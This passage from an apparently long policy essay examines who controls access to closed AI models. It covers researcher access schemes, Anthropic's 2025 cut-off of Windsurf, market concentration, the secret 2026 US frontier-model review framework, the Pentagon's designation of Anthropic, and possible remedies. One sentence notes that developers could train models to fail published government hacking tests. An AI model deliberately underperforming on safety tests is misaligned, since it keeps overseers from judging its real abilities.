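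Staged permissions would limit the number of people who could leak the most sensitive material. Many researchers could see output probabilities, fewer could fine-tune a model, and only a handful could examine its internals. But if a researcher explains a model's behaviour using training details covered by a confidentiality agreement, other researchers may be unable to read the explanation, let alone check it.

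Providers could give researchers several things they now lack while leaking almost no sensitive information. Keeping an old model version available to academics reveals no more than selling it did, and a fair appeals process reveals nothing about a model's design. Cost and inconvenience explain the absence of both better than security does. Usage figures are also fairly safe to release if suitably aggregated, though they might embarrass the company.

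Companies would still choose who gets access unless someone else made that decision. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research, or an outside organisation that mediates between researchers and several developers. Such a body would have to decide what counts as research and who deserves trust. It could also create new barriers for small groups or increase the power of the leading companies, for example if they controlled its budget. Harrington and Vermeulen also recommend independently mediated access, which they think would probably require government action.

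The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. National regulators vet the researchers, so platforms cannot just pick the ones they like. By early 2024, the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had used the law to request data on how the public used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A similar procedure could work for AI providers' usage data, but inspecting a model's internals would require rights well beyond access to platform data.

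## Who decides, and the concentration of control

Because every request to a closed model passes through the provider's computers, the provider sets the rules of use and can favour or turn away any customer, including researchers. It can also see how fast the products other companies build on it are growing, and change the model for everyone overnight. This control hardly affects someone who plans holidays with a chatbot and can switch to another in a minute, but it matters far more to a company whose whole product depends on one model, especially if the provider sells a competing product.

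### When the supplier is also a competitor

Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and both products compete with programming tools that run on these companies' models. A provider must count a customer's tokens to bill them, so it can track a rival tool's growth even under zero data retention. Suppose a start-up's use rises from 2 billion tokens a month to 8 billion, mostly in sessions that run for hours with nobody typing. The provider can guess that people want an agent that works overnight, and build one. A promise not to train on business data wouldn't prevent this, and the start-up would struggle to prove it had happened.

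Cutting off a competitor is easier to see. Windsurf was a start-up whose programming tool offered several companies' models. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, Windsurf did not get direct access. In early June, Anthropic also cut nearly all the capacity Windsurf was buying directly for older Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf had to rely on other hosts, which had less spare capacity, or ask users to use their own Anthropic API keys.

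Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Both reasons may be true, but the shortage explains why Anthropic rationed its models, not why it restricted Windsurf in particular. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought Windsurf, which soon regained direct access to Claude. Ownership therefore seems to have mattered more than the shortage.

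Anthropic understandably did not want to strengthen its main competitor. But the people who lost a working tool that week were mostly programmers with no part in the rivalry. Anthropic gives customers months of notice when it retires a model, and it could have given Windsurf at least a few weeks.

### How few suppliers there are

In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares, a sum called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

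40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

The remaining 12% of the market adds at most 144. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

These figures are a year old, and market shares change quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had 50% of the market in 2023 and Anthropic 12%. A supplier that can lose half its share in two years has a strong reason to treat customers well, so the index probably overstates the power of any one company. This doesn't apply to the US government's power, because all three companies are American and together they had 88% of the market.

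### The executive order of June 2026

A government needs one company's cooperation to control a closed model, but it has to find everyone who holds a copy of an open-weight one.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process in which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

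The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing's selection by importance tended to leave out such organisations, so government involvement could in principle widen access. But the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital or security firm that the government leaves off a partner list cannot use the order to challenge that decision.

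Early readers mostly thought Trump's AI cyber executive order was mild. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* called it timid, noting that a White House economic adviser had floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order expressly ruled out authorising mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that a government test of when a model becomes dangerous is the foundation a mandatory system would need.

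### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers instead of the public, at the government's request. OpenAI said the model did not cross its risk threshold, but that the model's abilities and some remaining uncertainty justified a phased release.

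It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration approved them, but OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government which customers were taking part. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news".

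Objections came from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing who got the model with "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access endangered the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted.

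On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, twelve days after the limited one. The wait was a small loss for most customers, but a security company whose competitor was among the 20 in the limited launch may have lost a contract because of it.

Later that month, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that the companies alone choose when and how widely to release a model (Quartz, 2026).

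### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. A developer therefore cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies. During the 30-day review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies take part, so the developer cannot name one official who is responsible for deciding whether the model qualifies.

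The largest AI companies have had an advantage in shaping the White House's review framework for frontier models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model on different users, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. Companies that were not invited to the August meetings could not comment on the draft or read the final framework. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published, and adds that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

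Open models are exempt from the review. This spares small developers a process they could hardly afford, but it also lets a company avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong commercial reasons not to publish the weights of their best models, but the exemption might persuade an undecided developer to do so.

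Secrecy about the test is easier to defend than secrecy about the procedure. If the government published the hacking tasks, developers could train their models to fail them. But publishing the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, the deadline for a decision and the name of the responsible office would barely help an attacker. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, though outsiders didn't know how the programme worked. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warned that partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

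The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved issues, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether a company could say no

Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the system was voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration. The argument is that OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best model offline, so it could expect trouble if it refused a request, even without a written rule or an explicit threat.

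Some evidence counts against this reading. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI may therefore have cooperated partly because it hoped to shape the process, or because it shared some of the government's worries. But nobody has reported a leading developer refusing and releasing its model anyway, which would be the best evidence that refusal is possible.

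Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would soon stop it if it tried. If the administration makes a request instead and a company complies, there is no order for a court to strike down. Informal pressure can therefore be harder to challenge than a formal rule, even if it restricts access just as much.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes have good reason to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries more about what secrecy permits. Officials could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's. They could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened,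 but under the present arrangement the public might never find out if it did.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a provider's power to limit how a government uses its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic.

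Two courts have since reached conflicting conclusions about parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

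The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A rifle maker cannot alter a rifle once a soldier has it, but a provider can retrain a model to refuse certain tasks, replace it with a new version or withdraw it. A commander who has planned an operation around the model may learn of the change at a critical moment.

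The argument is weaker as a reason for singling out Anthropic. Every provider of a closed model has the same power, including those the Pentagon kept using. The government can answer that only Anthropic had insisted on conditions and so seemed more likely to use that power. But that would make the designation depend on the company's stated views as well as its technology, which is close to what the California court objected to. The Commerce Department relied on the same power in June, when it wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours.

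A customer that fears interference can ask for a copy of the model on its own computers, where the provider cannot change it. The military could do this in its secure data centres, but it would have to install later fixes itself, and the provider could no longer see or stop misuse. A contract could instead forbid the provider to change or withdraw a version for two years. That would be less expensive, but it would not help if another part of the government ordered the withdrawal.

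### What other countries and firms can do

Foreign customers have more reason to worry, because a government they did not elect can cut them off. According to Axios, leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed the need for "tech sovereignty" to avoid depending on American companies, but knew they could not rely on homegrown AI alone. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had just signed the letter against Anthropic, was there to discuss wider access to advanced models.

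Britain's experience shows that an ally can't count on access to American models. The June suspension had already shut its AI Security Institute out of Fable 5. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". The institute has some of the most experienced testers in the world, so the delay could also deprive the United States of an early warning about problems with the models.

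A country can train its own model. Switzerland did so in 2025 with Apertus, a fully open model from two universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

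Training Apertus would take about 4.4 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $9 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Many countries could afford this, but Apertus was well behind the most capable models when it came out. Anthropic spends about a thousand times as much on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. A national model of this size can translate official letters or summarise local laws under domestic control, but it can't replace Mythos for finding software flaws.

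Using several suppliers costs less, and protects against some dangers much better than others. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance a year of a serious interruption of its own, and there is a 2% chance that a US government action cuts off all American models at once.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all access in a year |
|---|---|
| One American supplier | 6.9% |
| Two American suppliers | 2.2% |
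| One American supplier and an open-weight model run at home | 0.3% |

The last row assumes that the home system also fails 5% of the time, independently of the rest. Adding a second American supplier removes most of the risk from an outage or a commercial dispute, but none of the risk from US government action. The firm also has to adapt and test its instructions on both models, and repeat the work whenever either model changes. For a small company, that may cost more than the interruption it is trying to avoid.

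Of these options, only an open-weight model cannot be switched off by anyone. Its users accept older capabilities and pay for hardware or hosting. Many of the strongest such models are Chinese, so a European ministry that adopts one relies on Chinese developers to publish the next version instead of relying on American providers. This dependence is milder because the ministry keeps the version it has. It still needs chips, most of which are designed by American companies and subject to American export rules.

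### Control by someone other than the developer

Shevlane argued that governments or independent bodies could make decisions about access instead of developers. He compared rules on access to laws that forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also suggested a central repository that would host many developers' models, with expert staff making consistent decisions about access.

Shevlane doubts that publishing weights spreads power as its supporters hope. Someone who downloads a model is free to use it but has no say in how other people use it. "Democratising" AI can therefore mean letting everyone use the technology, or letting people decide together how society uses it, and the first can undermine the second. Wider availability also does not always help the weak most. An employee, for example, cannot use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss. Shevlane compares AI to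 handcuffs, which help the police far more than anyone else because the police have the legal right to use them.

This is a good answer to the claim that open weights automatically make power more equal, but it is less reassuring about controlled access. Since June 2026, the US government has taken part in decisions about access, as Shevlane said governments could, but through requests and an unpublished framework, and the public has gained no say. Shevlane also hoped controlled access could keep AI from governments that would use it for repression. Anthropic's attempt to rule out one kind of government surveillance led to a designation that could drive away customers. A developer can refuse a government only if the courts, or enough other customers, will protect it when the government retaliates.

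### Testing the remedies

People have proposed several ways to restrain whoever controls access. The table applies five of them to the Windsurf cut-off and the GPT-5.6 customer list.

| Remedy | Windsurf | GPT-5.6 list | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Would tell start-ups whether a sale to a rival costs them access | Would tell firms how to qualify | Companies publish terms; the government's framework is secret |
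| Notice and appeal | Would give time to move users | Would let a rejected firm ask for a second decision | For some retirements and bans, mostly at the provider's discretion |
| Outside boards | Could check whether capacity was really short | Could review the company's choices, not the government's | Not for decisions about customers |
| Competition law | Would help only if Anthropic was dominant | Does not restrain the government's own choices | Yes |
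| Statutory procedure | Depends on whether it covers private refusals | Would make officials give reasons and face a judge | No, only proposals |

Published rules are the least expensive remedy, and they help people who never complain. A start-up that knew Anthropic would drop it if it were sold to OpenAI could sign a second supplier before the sale. But a company can publish a rule that lets it refuse anyone for any reason, so publishing rules does little unless the company has some duty to follow them and explain exceptions.

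Advance notice would have helped Windsurf most. A provider could promise business customers 60 days' warning before withdrawing access, unless it suspects misuse. This would protect start-ups without giving hackers time to finish an attack. Appeals are harder to design, because a reviewer on the provider's staff has the same interest as the person who made the first decision.

An outside board would solve that problem for a small number of cases. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts, is a precedent, but it decides only a tiny fraction of the disputes users send it. A similar board would suit an AI provider's hardest cases, such as a ban on a competitor or a human rights group, better than thousands of routine refusals.

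On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX, signed an accord with Trump, which he called "morally binding". It calls for strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to examine the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

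In early December the companies agreed on dates for their pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each is to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the January date. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor might well find that a company's misuse monitoring does not work. But the published commitments concern safety, and none of them has the auditor examine whether the company treated a competitor fairly or why the government left a firm off a list.

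Competition law already applies, but a customer like Windsurf would probably lose a case. American courts generally let a company choose its customers, with a narrow exception for monopolists that end a profitable relationship to harm a rival. They rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half the market. European law can be stricter with a dominant company that has opened a platform to others. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp, before finishing its investigation. That speed would matter to a start-up, but WhatsApp's dominance is much easier to establish than Anthropic's.

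None of these remedies does much to constrain a government. Conner wants Congress to do so by passing a law that gives the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. A statute seems especially necessary for export controls, because current law exempts them from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies.

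Such a law could let officials suspend a model immediately for perhaps seven days, then require them to show a judge evidence for any extension. The judge could hear classified evidence in private and have independent experts test it. In the Fable 5 case, officials would have had one week instead of nearly three to answer Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things. The procedure would have to cover requests as well as orders, or officials could avoid the judge by asking the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.
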